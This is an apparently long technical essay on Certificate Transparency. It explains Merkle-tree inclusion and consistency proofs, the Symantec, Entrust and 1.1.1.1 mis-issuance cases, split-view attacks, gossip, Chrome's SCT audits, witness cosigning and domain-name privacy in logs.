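DigiNotar never established exactly what the intruder had signed. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's CAs. Someone had tampered with the log files, which were on those same servers, so the investigators could not infer anything from a lack of suspicious entries. They concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on September 3, most browser makers did the same around then, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

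### Putting certificates in a public log

The break-in helped motivate a system called Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) described it in *Certificate Transparency*, an experimental internet standard. All three worked at Google, and Langley was the engineer who had argued against online revocation checks. They wanted CAs to submit every certificate to public logs, and browsers to refuse any certificate that came without proof of submission. The bank could then search the logs for bank.example and find any certificate it had not asked for.

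Anyone may submit a certificate to a log. To keep out spam, the log accepts only certificates whose signatures lead back to a CA on its list. It also stores the whole chain of signatures, so the CA can't later avoid blame.

An ordinary public list would not be enough, because whoever runs it could quietly delete an entry. Certificate Transparency logs use a Merkle tree so that outsiders can catch this. Here is the tree for a log with eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7:

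```
                  top hash
               /            \
          h0123              h4567
         /     \            /     \
      h01       h23      h45       h67
     /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3  h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The log's software hashes each certificate to get the leaves, h0 to h7. It then joins neighboring hashes and hashes the result, and repeats this until only the top hash is left. With ‖ for joining two strings, the calculations for certificate 5 and the hash above it are

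h5 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ certificate 5)

h45 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5).

The extra byte at the start differs between leaves and inner hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other. If the number of certificates isn't a power of two, some branches on the right are shorter, but the method is the same.

Changing certificate 2 would change h2, and therefore h23, h0123 and the top hash, so the 32-byte top hash commits the operator to every certificate in the log. The operator regularly adds new certificates to the tree and signs the new top hash.

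### Two kinds of proof

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log without requiring anyone to download the whole log. Suppose the bank has certificate 5 and the signed top hash. The log sends it three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123, and the bank's software does the following:

1. It hashes certificate 5 to get h5.
2. It combines h4 with h5 to get h45.
3. It combines h45 with h67 to get h4567.
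4. It combines h0123 with h4567 and compares the result with the signed top hash.

If the two match, certificate 5 is in the tree. The operator can't feasibly fake a proof for a certificate that isn't there, because they would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so for a log with n entries it needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a billion entries, it needs at most 30, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

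A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Say the bank saved the signed top hash when the log had six certificates. That tree had no h67, so its top hash was h0123 combined with h45. The log now has eight certificates and sends the bank h0123, h45 and h67. The bank's software combines the first two and checks that it gets the old top hash. Then it combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, combines h0123 with h4567, and checks that it gets the new top hash. Both calculations use the same h0123 and h45, so the first six certificates must be the same in both versions. For a billion entries, a consistency proof takes at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

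### The timestamp in the certificate

A CA's customers don't want to wait while a log updates its tree, so the system lets the log operator make a signed promise first. A CA usually issues a certificate in these steps:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which contains the same information as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends the precertificate to several logs.
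2. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. This is the operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the SCTs in the final certificate and signs it.
4. When a customer connects to the bank, the browser checks the SCTs using the logs' public keys, which it already has. Many browsers require SCTs from at least two logs.

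The standard treats issuing a bad precertificate as equal to issuing a bad certificate, so a CA can't excuse one in the log by saying it never finished the certificate.

The browser doesn't have to contact the log, so these checks avoid the delays and outages of OCSP. But the browser is accepting the operator's promise to log the certificate, without an inclusion proof. If the operator signs an SCT but never adds the certificate, anyone with the SCT can later ask for the proof, and failure to provide it is evidence of misconduct. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also warns that an operator could escape these audits by showing different people different versions of the log (a split view).

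If a browser requires SCTs and the log operators keep their promises, every certificate the browser accepts will be in a public log within about a day. A CA can still issue a false certificate, and the attacker can use it immediately. The log operator doesn't know whether the bank asked for the certificate, so someone has to read the log, recognize the certificate as false, and persuade the CA or the browser makers to act.

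An attacker can use an unlogged certificate against anyone whose browser doesn't require SCTs. Chrome began requiring logging for extended validation (EV) certificates on January 1, 2015, and for all certificates issued after April 30, 2018. Apple followed in October 2018. Firefox did not require it on desktop computers until version 135, in February 2025.

### Symantec

The first big test came within nine months of Chrome's rule for EV certificates. On September 14, 2015, Thawte, a CA brand owned by the security company Symantec, issued an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had discovered it through the logs. Symantec had created the precertificate during an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think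 it had put users at risk.

Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organizations, which had not known about them. Google searched the logs again and found several more within minutes. After another audit, Symantec announced on October 12 that it had found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. The industry's rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. Google was worried that Symantec could not work out the size of its own problem, even after someone had pointed it out. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016.

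On January 19, 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published the results of another search of the logs. He had looked for certificates with words such as "test" or "example" in the holder's details and found about 270 suspicious ones from several CAs. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) reports that Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner that it allowed to check applicants and issue certificates. It also reports that 31 of the 127 were still valid and that CrossCert had issued the latest of them the day before Ayer's post.

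Symantec already had controls that should have prevented this. Its software had flagged the certificates as suspect, but CrossCert's managers told staff to override the flags. CrossCert also had annual audits, but the auditors had reported no problems before one person found the certificates in the logs. The 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so the latest audit, which ended in June 2016, could not have caught them. Symantec also learned that CrossCert had left some of its issuing CAs out of the auditors' sample to save money, and that the auditors' report did not mention this.

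Other CAs began checking their own records. Eight days after Ayer's post, Rowley (2017) told the CA/Browser Forum in *Test Certificates* that DigiCert had searched public log data and found improper test certificates issued under the Verizon name.

Google kept questioning Symantec, and in March 2017 it said that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. At least four outside organizations could issue certificates through Symantec's systems without enough supervision. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated and insisted that it had identified only 127 improper certificates, none of which had harmed anyone. The two figures probably measure different things, since Google was also concerned about certificates whose checks it could no longer rely on.

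Google could not remove Symantec from Chrome all at once without showing users many warnings. In early 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, and its certificates accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox performed. (The second figure overstates Symantec's share of sites, because popular sites are counted many times.) Google therefore proposed that Chrome lower the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates with each release. In the public discussion, one site owner complained that Google was hurting tens of thousands of honest sites to punish a CA. Another participant replied that when a CA loses trust, everything it signed loses trust too.

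The final plan was simpler. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec would sell its certificate business to DigiCert, which would issue all new certificates from its own systems starting December 1, 2017. Chrome 66, in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 1, 2016. Chrome 70, that October, would reject the rest, except a few issued by independently run CAs. Symantec had been required to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016, so outsiders could at least inspect the ones Chrome accepted for longer. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Google carried out these steps, and Mozilla scheduled similar ones for Firefox.

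Symantec, one of the largest CAs, was removed just over three years after one of its precertificates appeared in a public log. Public logs supplied the first evidence in both 2015 and 2017. Much of the later evidence came from Symantec's answers to questions, which it had to provide because Google and Mozilla could remove it from their root stores. A researcher with the same log data but without a root program's backing could have embarrassed Symantec, but probably couldn't have forced it out of the business.

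### Entrust

The main evidence for removing Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, came from the incident reports that CAs publish when they break the rules, rather than from logs. On June 27, 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It described a pattern of concerning behavior in these reports over several years, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Google to Block Entrust Certificates in Chrome Starting November 2024* (2024). Mozilla had published its own list of Entrust's problems in May, and *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces them back to 2020.

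Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events behind the decision had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Google's complaint was about Entrust's reliability, so it would stand even if he was right about each incident. A CA that repeatedly breaks small rules and corrects its mistakes slowly may also handle a serious one badly. Without public reports, only Entrust and perhaps a few browser makers could have seen the pattern.

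The logs mainly helped by making the penalty less disruptive. Chrome rejects an Entrust certificate by default if its earliest SCT is from after November 11, 2024. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so sites had time to find another CA.

Google could have used the start date in each certificate, but the CA chooses that date and can backdate it, as Symantec once did for a customer. An SCT carries the log's signature, so Entrust would have needed a dishonest log operator's help to get around the cutoff. Google could not have applied this method to all of Symantec's certificates in 2017, because Symantec had not been required to log most of the older ones.

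### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into network addresses. Millions of devices use it, and many connect to it securely, which requires a certificate for the address itself. Someone who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and controlled a user's traffic could read the user's queries and send the user to the wrong sites.

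Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina submitted them to public logs, where anyone could have found them. Cloudflare did not notice for more than 18 months, although it runs logs itself and offers customers alerts about new certificates for their domains.

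Someone raised the matter on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its program for security researchers, and its staff misjudged both. On September 3 Youfu Zhang posted *Incident Report* (2025) to a public mailing list, giving the details and noting that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare replied to a mailing-list report within 34 minutes. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

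Cloudflare gives three reasons why its monitoring failed:

- Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses, only those for domain names.
- It had not built good enough filters. The company manages so many names that its staff could not review every new certificate by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all of its domains.

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal tests, that someone had entered the wrong address, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this. It found no evidence of an attack, but it probably would not have seen an attacker who sat between a user and 1.1.1.1.

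The danger was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices did not trust Fina, though Microsoft's root store did. Most programs that connect securely to 1.1.1.1 don't require SCTs, so those that trusted Fina would have accepted an unlogged certificate from it. Cloudflare therefore calls the detection lucky and urges root programs that trust Fina to consider requiring all their CAs to log certificates.

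### Who reads the logs

The owner of a small site can usually recognize a false certificate easily, because the site has only a few real ones. Finding it among billions of log entries is harder, so most owners rely on a log monitor, a service that downloads the logs and lets people search them or sends alerts.

Li, Lin and colleagues tested five such services in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), using about 3 million certificates for 6,000 websites. None could guarantee to return every certificate for a domain, and for some domains even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. Site owners could not realistically do the work themselves, because the logs they would have needed to follow were growing by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. The services may have improved since then, but the volume has also grown. A customer who gets no alert still can't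 tell whether the monitor found nothing wrong or missed a certificate.

Cloudflare, by contrast, got too many results. The same could happen with records of AI agents. A user who asked for one flight to Oslo would spot a second ticket at once, but a company whose agents buy thousands of tickets a day would need software to check purchases against the ones it expected.

### What the logs cost to run

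Most logs belong to companies that already have a stake in certificates, including Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. The 2013 standard forbids operators from putting conditions on reading or sharing the data, which makes it hard to charge readers. A drawback for certificate holders is that logging makes the names of their internal servers public.

Certificate Transparency logs need a lot of storage, though their proofs are small. At ten million certificates a day, Let's Encrypt alone would issue about 3.65 billion a year. An inclusion proof in a log of that size would need only 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes, but the operator would have to keep all 3.65 billion entries available. Shorter certificate lifetimes increase the storage needed, because every renewal adds an entry. Operators limit the growth by splitting their logs by expiry date, so that they can eventually close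 the older parts.

Logs can also fail from errors that an ordinary database would survive. In 2021 a single wrong bit ruined DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. One leaf hash in its tree did not match its certificate, probably because of a hardware error, and DigiCert had already signed a top hash that included the mistake. Correcting the leaf would have changed the top hash, and an append-only log must never change a top hash it has signed, so the log had to stop taking new certificates. Requiring SCTs from more than one log helps certificates survive this kind of failure.

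In the original design, a log is a live service that looks up entries and calculates proofs on request. In 2024, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda and Let's Encrypt introduced a cheaper design called Sunlight. A Sunlight log writes its entries and hashes to ordinary files that do not change once they are full. Readers download the files and calculate the proofs themselves, so the operator can use cheap storage and let standard web caches handle most of the traffic. Sunlight also adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the SCT, which adds a short wait but removes the long merge delay. In 2025, Let's Encrypt announced that it would close its older logs and keep only the new kind.

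### Merkle Tree Certificates

A larger change is under way because quantum computers could eventually break the signatures that certificates use now. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that current signatures can be as small as 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, a new standard scheme that resists quantum computers, takes 2,420. A certificate with its CA's signature and two SCTs has three signatures, so the total would rise from 192 bytes to 7,260 on every new connection. Log entries would grow too, since each contains a public key and the CA's signature.

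Their proposal combines issuing a certificate with logging it. At present a CA signs a certificate and sends it to someone else's log. Under the proposal, the CA would run its own log and issue certificates in this way:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, as it does now.
2. It adds an entry to its log and signs the new state of the tree. The entry contains a hash of the site's public key instead of the key itself, and no signature.
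3. Outside organizations called cosigners check that the CA has only added to the log, and then sign the tree as well. Some also keep a full copy.
4. The CA gives the site a certificate made up of the site's information, an inclusion proof and the signatures on the tree.

A certificate would then be valid only once it was in a log, so browsers would no longer have to accept a promise to add it later. Log operators could also delete long-expired entries without disrupting users.

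Certificates of this kind still contain several large signatures, but a smaller version omits them. The browser's maker would periodically check the signatures on recent parts of the CAs' trees and send the hashes of those parts to every browser. A site could then send only its information and an inclusion proof. If one of those parts held 4 million entries, the proof would take 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, about a tenth of the 7,260 bytes above. This works only if the browser is up to date and the certificate is old enough to be in a part that the browser has. Otherwise, the site would send the longer version.

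Employees of Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys wrote the design, so two major browser makers have contributed to it. It was still a draft in July 2026, and its details could change. Cosigning would make it harder for a CA to rewrite its log, but it would not show whether the bank had asked for a particular certificate. The bank, or a monitor working for it, would still have to check.

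## Gossip and witnesses: checking that a log shows everyone the same record

The bank can find a false certificate in a log only if it sees the same version of the log as its customers do. In a split view, a dishonest operator keeps one version for the victim and another for everyone else, and an inclusion proof doesn't reveal the difference.

### One log, two versions

Suppose an attacker has a false certificate for bank.example and controls a log that already holds certificates 0 to 6. The operator builds two trees. In the public tree, certificate 7 is an ordinary one for some other site. In the victim's tree, certificate 7 is the false one, with hash h7′. Every hash between that leaf and the top then changes too:

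h67′ = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h6 ‖ h7′)

h4567′ = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67′)

T′ = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567′)

The operator signs both T′ and the public top hash, T. If the victim's browser asks for proof that the false certificate is in the log, the operator sends h6, h45 and h0123, which lead to T′. If the bank's monitor asks about the ordinary certificate 7, the operator sends the same three hashes, and they lead to T. Both trees extend the earlier tree of seven certificates, so consistency proofs also work. The operator can keep both versions going for years, as long as nobody sees more than one.

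Anyone who has both T and T′ can expose the fraud. A log operator signs each top hash together with the size of the tree and the time. Two different top hashes for a tree of eight certificates, both validly signed by the same log, prove that the operator cheated, and anyone can check this without trusting the person who found them. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) calls such a conflict the only perfect evidence of misbehavior. Two signed top hashes also conflict if the later one is for a smaller tree.

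The evidence is weaker if the trees have different sizes, because their top hashes would differ even if the operator were honest. The person comparing them has to ask the operator for a consistency proof. A dishonest operator can't supply one, but can ignore the request and blame an outage. Chuat and colleagues therefore treat a missing proof as a warning that other parties should confirm by requesting the proof themselves.

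### Gossip between browsers and websites

To find such conflicts, parties can exchange the signed top hashes they have received, a practice engineers call gossip. Chuat and colleagues proposed attaching these messages to ordinary web traffic. Each browser and website would keep the signed top hash of the largest tree it had seen, send it with each request or reply, and fetch a consistency proof from the log whenever the other side's tree was a different size. In an improved version, each message contained two signed top hashes and the proof connecting them, so the recipient rarely had to contact the log.

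A simulation covered a year of traffic in 112 countries, with about 2.5 million browsers and 287 popular websites. In every two-hour period, the browsers made about 7 million secure connections. Gossiping top hashes alone caused about 602,000 extra queries to the log, equal to 8.58% of connections. Including the proofs cut this to about 408 queries, or 0.0058%.

With the improved version, about 70% of the browsers had a signed top hash from the past 24 hours. The share was still 64% when google.com was the only website taking part. But the simulation measured how fast top hashes spread and included no attacks. Its browsing patterns came from a single day of traffic on a Swiss university network.

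Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, a draft internet standard, combined three methods:

- The browser saves each site's certificates and SCTs (the log operators' signed promises to include a certificate) and returns them to the same site on a later visit. The site passes them to auditors, who check the logs. If someone had impersonated the bank, the real bank would receive the false certificate once the customer reached it again.
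- Browsers and auditors leave signed top hashes at websites and pick up the ones that others have left.
- The browser sends everything to an auditor that the user trusts. This suits a company that already monitors its own network, but a private user would be handing over their browsing history.

Exchanging top hashes can show that an operator cheated without showing which site was the target. Returning the certificates to the site identifies the target.

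### Why browsers did not gossip

An SCT belongs to one certificate, so it reveals which site the user visited. The draft therefore has browsers return SCTs only to the site they came from. *AD Review*, a standards reviewer's comments on an earlier version, describes how even this can leak information. If a user visited a site from one place, then started the browser somewhere else, and the browser returned the SCT automatically, the site could link the two locations. The 2018 version forbids sending SCTs in the background.

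A signed top hash is safer because everyone should receive the same one. But an operator could give one user a rare top hash and recognize it when it turned up at another site. The draft therefore tells browsers to ignore any log that signs more than one top hash an hour, and any top hash more than 14 days old. That leaves 336 possible top hashes per log (14 × 24). Two logs together still allow 112,896 combinations (336²). The draft leaves open whether two cooperating sites could use these combinations to track someone.

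When a browser asks a log for an inclusion proof, the log's operator learns which site the user visited. The draft requires browsers to disguise these requests, for example by sending them through the DNS or the Tor anonymity network. It notes that DNS requests are unencrypted, so they may reveal the sites to others.

Websites had little reason to take part. They would have had to install software and store other people's evidence, which the draft estimates at 732 megabytes for a server with 10,000 domains. A browser that passed on top hashes without fetching proofs would have helped others but gained no direct protection. The draft's IETF page shows that it expired without becoming a standard. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports that gossip had almost no real-world use, and attributes this to designs that needed blockchains, communication among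 many parties or major changes to the internet.

Gossip also fails if the attacker can isolate the victim. The draft sends gossip messages over the same encrypted connections as web pages, so that blocking them would disrupt browsing too. An attacker who controls the victim's only internet connection may accept that disruption, or may impersonate the websites as well. Chuat and colleagues expected that an attack on a whole country would be discovered when one user took a device abroad. That is plausible when there are millions of victims, but a single victim may not take a device abroad.

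*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) suggested having routers and other network equipment collect any signed top hashes that passed through unencrypted. Users would not have to gossip, and an attacker who didn't know where the collectors were would find it hard to fool them all. But somebody would still have to run the collectors, and the collectors could not read encrypted messages.

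### Chrome's sampled audits

Chrome instead requires SCTs from logs with different operators, so an attacker has to corrupt at least two operators. It also used to require that one of the logs be Google's. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, explains that Google introduced this rule when there were few operators and dropped it in April 2022, after Chrome had begun auditing SCTs.

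The audits started in 2021 with users who had turned on Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a more private method for everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing altogether. It works as follows:

1. Chrome selects about one in 10,000 secure connections and picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random.
2. If the SCT is among 1,024 popular ones on a list that Google has sent to the browser, the audit ends.
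3. Otherwise, Chrome hashes the matching log entry and sends Google the first 20 bits of the hash, with no cookies.
4. Google returns the rest of every hash it knows that begins with those 20 bits. Chrome looks for a match on the user's own machine.
5. If there is no match, Chrome reports the SCT to Google. One copy of Chrome can send at most three such reports, ever.

The sampling rate and limits come from Chrome engineers' answers to Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. The 20-bit figure comes from a copy of Chrome's code on GitCode. Twenty bits allow 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, hash prefixes, so if Google had a billion hashes, roughly 950 would share each prefix. That seems to hide the user's site well.

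Lehmkuhl, then a doctoral student at MIT, pointed out that more than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains. On average, about one other popular site shares the same 20 bits, so Google could usually narrow the visit to two likely sites. A Chrome engineer replied, conceding the oversight, but thought it did little harm because the audits are rare, carry no login information and leave the user some deniability.

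The low sampling rate also limits what Chrome can catch. If each of the 300,000 or so victims of the DigiNotar attack had made one connection with Chrome, the audits would have selected about 30 of those connections. If a single victim makes a single connection, the chance that the audits select it is one in 10,000. The same engineer said that the audits were not effective against targeted attacks but worked well for finding accidental failures. The audits had recently found that a log called Sabre 2025h1 had failed to publish certificates on time.

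The 2021 design shortened each hash to 12 bytes. Tom Ritter, who had co-written the gossip draft, warned that an attacker could try to fool the comparison by generating SCTs until the shortened hash of one matched a hash Google knew. DeBlasio expected to use longer hashes as a result.

Lehmkuhl suggested that Chrome could audit more often by using private information retrieval, a method of searching a database without revealing the query to its owner. Raising the rate to one in 2,500 for the 5% of visits that go to the least popular sites would increase the number of audits by only about 15%. Protecting individuals against targeted attacks would need a far higher rate, which Lehmkuhl thought might be practical for popular sites.

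Google also checks the logs directly. Slides on Transparency.dev, a site for people who build transparency logs, describe a Chrome monitor that tests whether each log's trees are consistent. A dishonest operator would presumably show that monitor the public version of its log.

### Witnesses that sign before anyone relies on the log

Gossip and audits find a split view after the victim has already accepted the false certificate. Witness cosigning is meant to stop the victim's software from accepting it at all. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, applies it to a service where people look up each other's encryption keys by email address:

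1. The log operator adds an entry and signs the new top hash.
2. The operator sends it to several independent witnesses, with a proof that the new tree extends the last one each witness signed.
3. Each witness checks the proof and adds its signature.
4. The user's software accepts the entry only with an inclusion proof and a top hash that enough witnesses have signed.

In the earlier example, an honest witness that has signed T will refuse to sign T′, because no consistency proof can connect them. The witness needs to store only the latest top hash for each log. It doesn't read the entries, so someone else still has to check them for false ones.

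Valsorda's server collects the signatures and delivers them with the proof. This adds less than a second to publishing a new entry. In the design by Meiklejohn and colleagues, users' software collects the signatures, and each user can decide how many to require.

### How many signatures are enough

Suppose there are n witnesses, the customer's software requires c signatures, and the bank's monitor requires m. If the two accept different versions of the log, at least c + m − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never does that. If at most f witnesses collude with the operator, a split view is therefore impossible as long as

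c + m − n > f.

| Witnesses (n) | Signatures the user requires (c) | Signatures the monitor requires (m) | Colluding witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

With Valsorda's keyserver, users and monitors alike require signatures from two of three witnesses. A dishonest operator could show T to one honest witness and T′ to the other, and have a colluding third witness sign both. One colluding witness is therefore enough to defeat the protection, although Valsorda says it takes a quorum. Valsorda recommends that if users require only three signatures out of ten, monitors should regularly get at least eight. The two groups of signers must then share at least one witness, so a split view requires at least one dishonest witness to sign both versions.

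Requiring every signature would be safest, but then one broken witness could stop the log. If users and monitors both require k of n signatures, and the f colluding witnesses might also refuse to sign, k must be greater than (n + f)/2 but no more than n − f. This is possible only if n > 3f. Tolerating three dishonest witnesses takes at least ten witnesses, with seven signatures required.

An operator could also show the monitor an old top hash from before the false entry. The witnesses' signatures on it would be genuine. Valsorda's first version missed this, and the fix was to check that the signatures are recent.

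### Which witnesses run in 2026

Several organizations run witnesses, but many are for testing. The Witness Network, which Valsorda used, keeps lists of logs that its members' witnesses automatically follow. Valsorda's keyserver relies on witnesses from Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own company, Geomys. The Google witness is a development version, which Transparency.dev warns against relying on for any reason. Google also has a more stable staging witness and is still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes the company's witness as likely to encounter bugs, with no staff on call if it fails.

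Sigsum, an open-source project for logging software signatures, has a production policy that uses two logs and three witnesses, operated by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). All three companies have the same parent. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

The arithmetic above works only if f counts everyone who might act together. If the parent company could direct all three, their signatures would give little more protection than one. Google's ArmoredWitness network had a similar limitation because one Google team was responsible for it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* therefore lists more independent operators among the network's needs.

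### Adding revocation

An issuer can also show different people different revocation records. It could tell a bank that a stolen certificate is revoked while telling a victim's browser that it is still good. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that covers both certificates and revocations. Users have to trust that no more than a fixed number f of the monitors (for example, eight) are corrupt, but they don't have to trust any particular CA or log operator.

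The monitors exchange what they have seen and then sign it jointly, according to Conference Intel's *CTng*, a summary of the conference talk. Comparing records first could reduce the number of signatures needed. If at most f monitors are dishonest and the honest ones always hear from one another before they sign, f + 1 signatures are enough (nine when f = 8), because at least one must come from an honest monitor. But that might not be enough if an attacker delayed the monitors' messages.

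The abstract of *CTng* describes the effect on performance as minimal and says that browsers can check certificates without giving up users' privacy. The design would still need monitors with operators independent enough to make the limit on f believable, and Sigsum has had trouble finding even three.

### Choosing a method

| | Gossip through websites | Chrome's audits | Witness cosigning |
|---|---|---|---|
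| When it works | After the attack, once the conflicting records meet | After the attack, if Chrome samples the connection | Before the user's software accepts the entry |
| Extra traffic | Small messages on many connections | One lookup per 10,000 connections at most, with up to 4 megabytes in the reply | A consistency proof to each witness, and a few signatures for each user |
| What it reveals | Sites visited, if browsers share SCTs with outsiders | 20 bits of a hash and the user's IP address | Nothing about the user, if signatures come with the entry |
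| If the user is offline | The evidence waits on the device | No lookup | The user can still check a saved proof |

CTng is closest to witness cosigning, although its monitors would need extra time to compare records. With cosigning, the log operator has to be online to reach the witnesses, but the user does not, so cosigning is practical for checking a software download on an offline machine.

If only a few companies read a log, they can gossip. Five companies could each post the latest signed top hash to a shared channel every hour, for a total of 120 short messages a day. They already know who the others are, and the top hashes don't expose the entries. An hour's delay may be too long if an entry authorizes something irreversible, such as an agent's large payment. The companies could then act as witnesses for the log and sign each new top hash before anyone relies on it.

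Witness cosigning suits a log that the public reads, because most readers will never compare records and shouldn't have to reveal what they looked up. Audits like Chrome's are a useful addition because they can catch an operator who promises to publish an entry and then doesn't.

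## Key transparency: keeping log entries private

Witnesses can confirm that everyone sees the same log, but they can't keep its contents private. If the bank gets a certificate for payroll-test.bank.example, anyone who reads the certificate logs learns that this server exists. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, notes that the logs can also reveal usernames, email addresses, business relationships and unreleased products.

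### How quickly strangers use a logged name

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, measured how fast this happens. They created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names and revealed them only by getting certificates for them. They also ran the DNS server for those names, so they saw every lookup.

The first lookup of each name came between 73 seconds and a little over three minutes after its certificate entered a log. Within about two hours, strangers had tried to connect to nine of the 11 sites. One machine tried 30 ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections, probably to find a way in. It belonged to a network known for ignoring abuse complaints.

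The logs also help people guess names that aren't in them. Scheitle and colleagues attached common labels such as "mail" and "api" to known domains and got 210.7 million candidates, of which about 18.8 million existed.

In a later and larger experiment, *Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis) studied the bots that read certificate logs and probe new websites, and recorded more than 1.5 million requests from 31,898 IP addresses. Names are especially useful for finding machines with the newer IPv6 addresses, which are too numerous to try one by one. *How Did You Find That Address?* (Kappes, Steger and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners looking for such machines get names from various sources, so hiding names in the logs would not stop them all.

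Publishing domain names in the logs also helps defenders. Scheitle and colleagues searched the logs for names imitating five well-known services, including Apple and PayPal, and found more than 126,000 likely phishing domains.

### Why the names stayed public

Some CAs' customers wanted to hide parts of their domain names in the logs, a practice called redaction. Symantec ran a separate log, Deneb, for certificates with hidden subdomains. In May 2016 Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team explained in the public discussion thread *Name Redaction* that Chrome would not accept this as logging.

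Two months earlier, Sleevi (2016) had asked CAs and site owners in *Policy Discussion* how much redaction Chrome might allow. Unlimited redaction was unworkable because no site owner could tell whether an entry for "?.com" concerned them. One compromise would have allowed "?.secret.bank.example" but not "?.bank.example". The bank could not tell whether the shorter form stood for a harmless test server or its main website.

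Stradling proposed replacing each hidden label with its hash, so that the bank could hash the names it knew and look for matches. But a stranger could do the same with common labels like "mail". The draft therefore mentions Andrew Ayer's alternative of hashing a random value, called a salt, and putting the salt only in the final certificate. A stranger who had only the log entry could not test a guess. The redaction draft expired in 2017 without becoming a standard.

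Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* collects the arguments on both sides. The hardest problem arises when the bank finds a redacted certificate it doesn't recognize and has to ask the CA for the full name. Allowing the person who obtained the certificate to object would let an attacker block the request, but without that right, someone might use the process to expose an honest site's hidden names.

Redaction also offered only weak secrecy. Anyone who came across the full certificate could submit it to a log, where it would stay permanently. Hiding subdomains would not help a company launching a product at its own new domain. Chrome's refusal seems right, since the logs exist to expose false certificates and redaction would have made those harder to detect.

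Chrome still has no way to hide names in publicly trusted certificates, and Chromium's documentation says there are no plans to add one. A site owner can instead use a wildcard certificate for *.internal.bank.example, which covers many servers without naming them, but its private key needs more careful protection. A company can also use a private CA for servers that only its staff visit.

### Hiding the entries in a messaging directory

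Messaging services have a harder privacy problem because their records are about people. When Alice sends Bob an encrypted message on WhatsApp, her phone gets Bob's public key from WhatsApp's server. If the server were hacked or its operator were dishonest, it could supply its own key instead, read the message, and encrypt it again with Bob's real key before passing it on.

Alice and Bob can detect this by comparing a 60-digit code in person or over the phone. They have to repeat the comparison whenever one of them changes phones. A group of 100 people has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to check.

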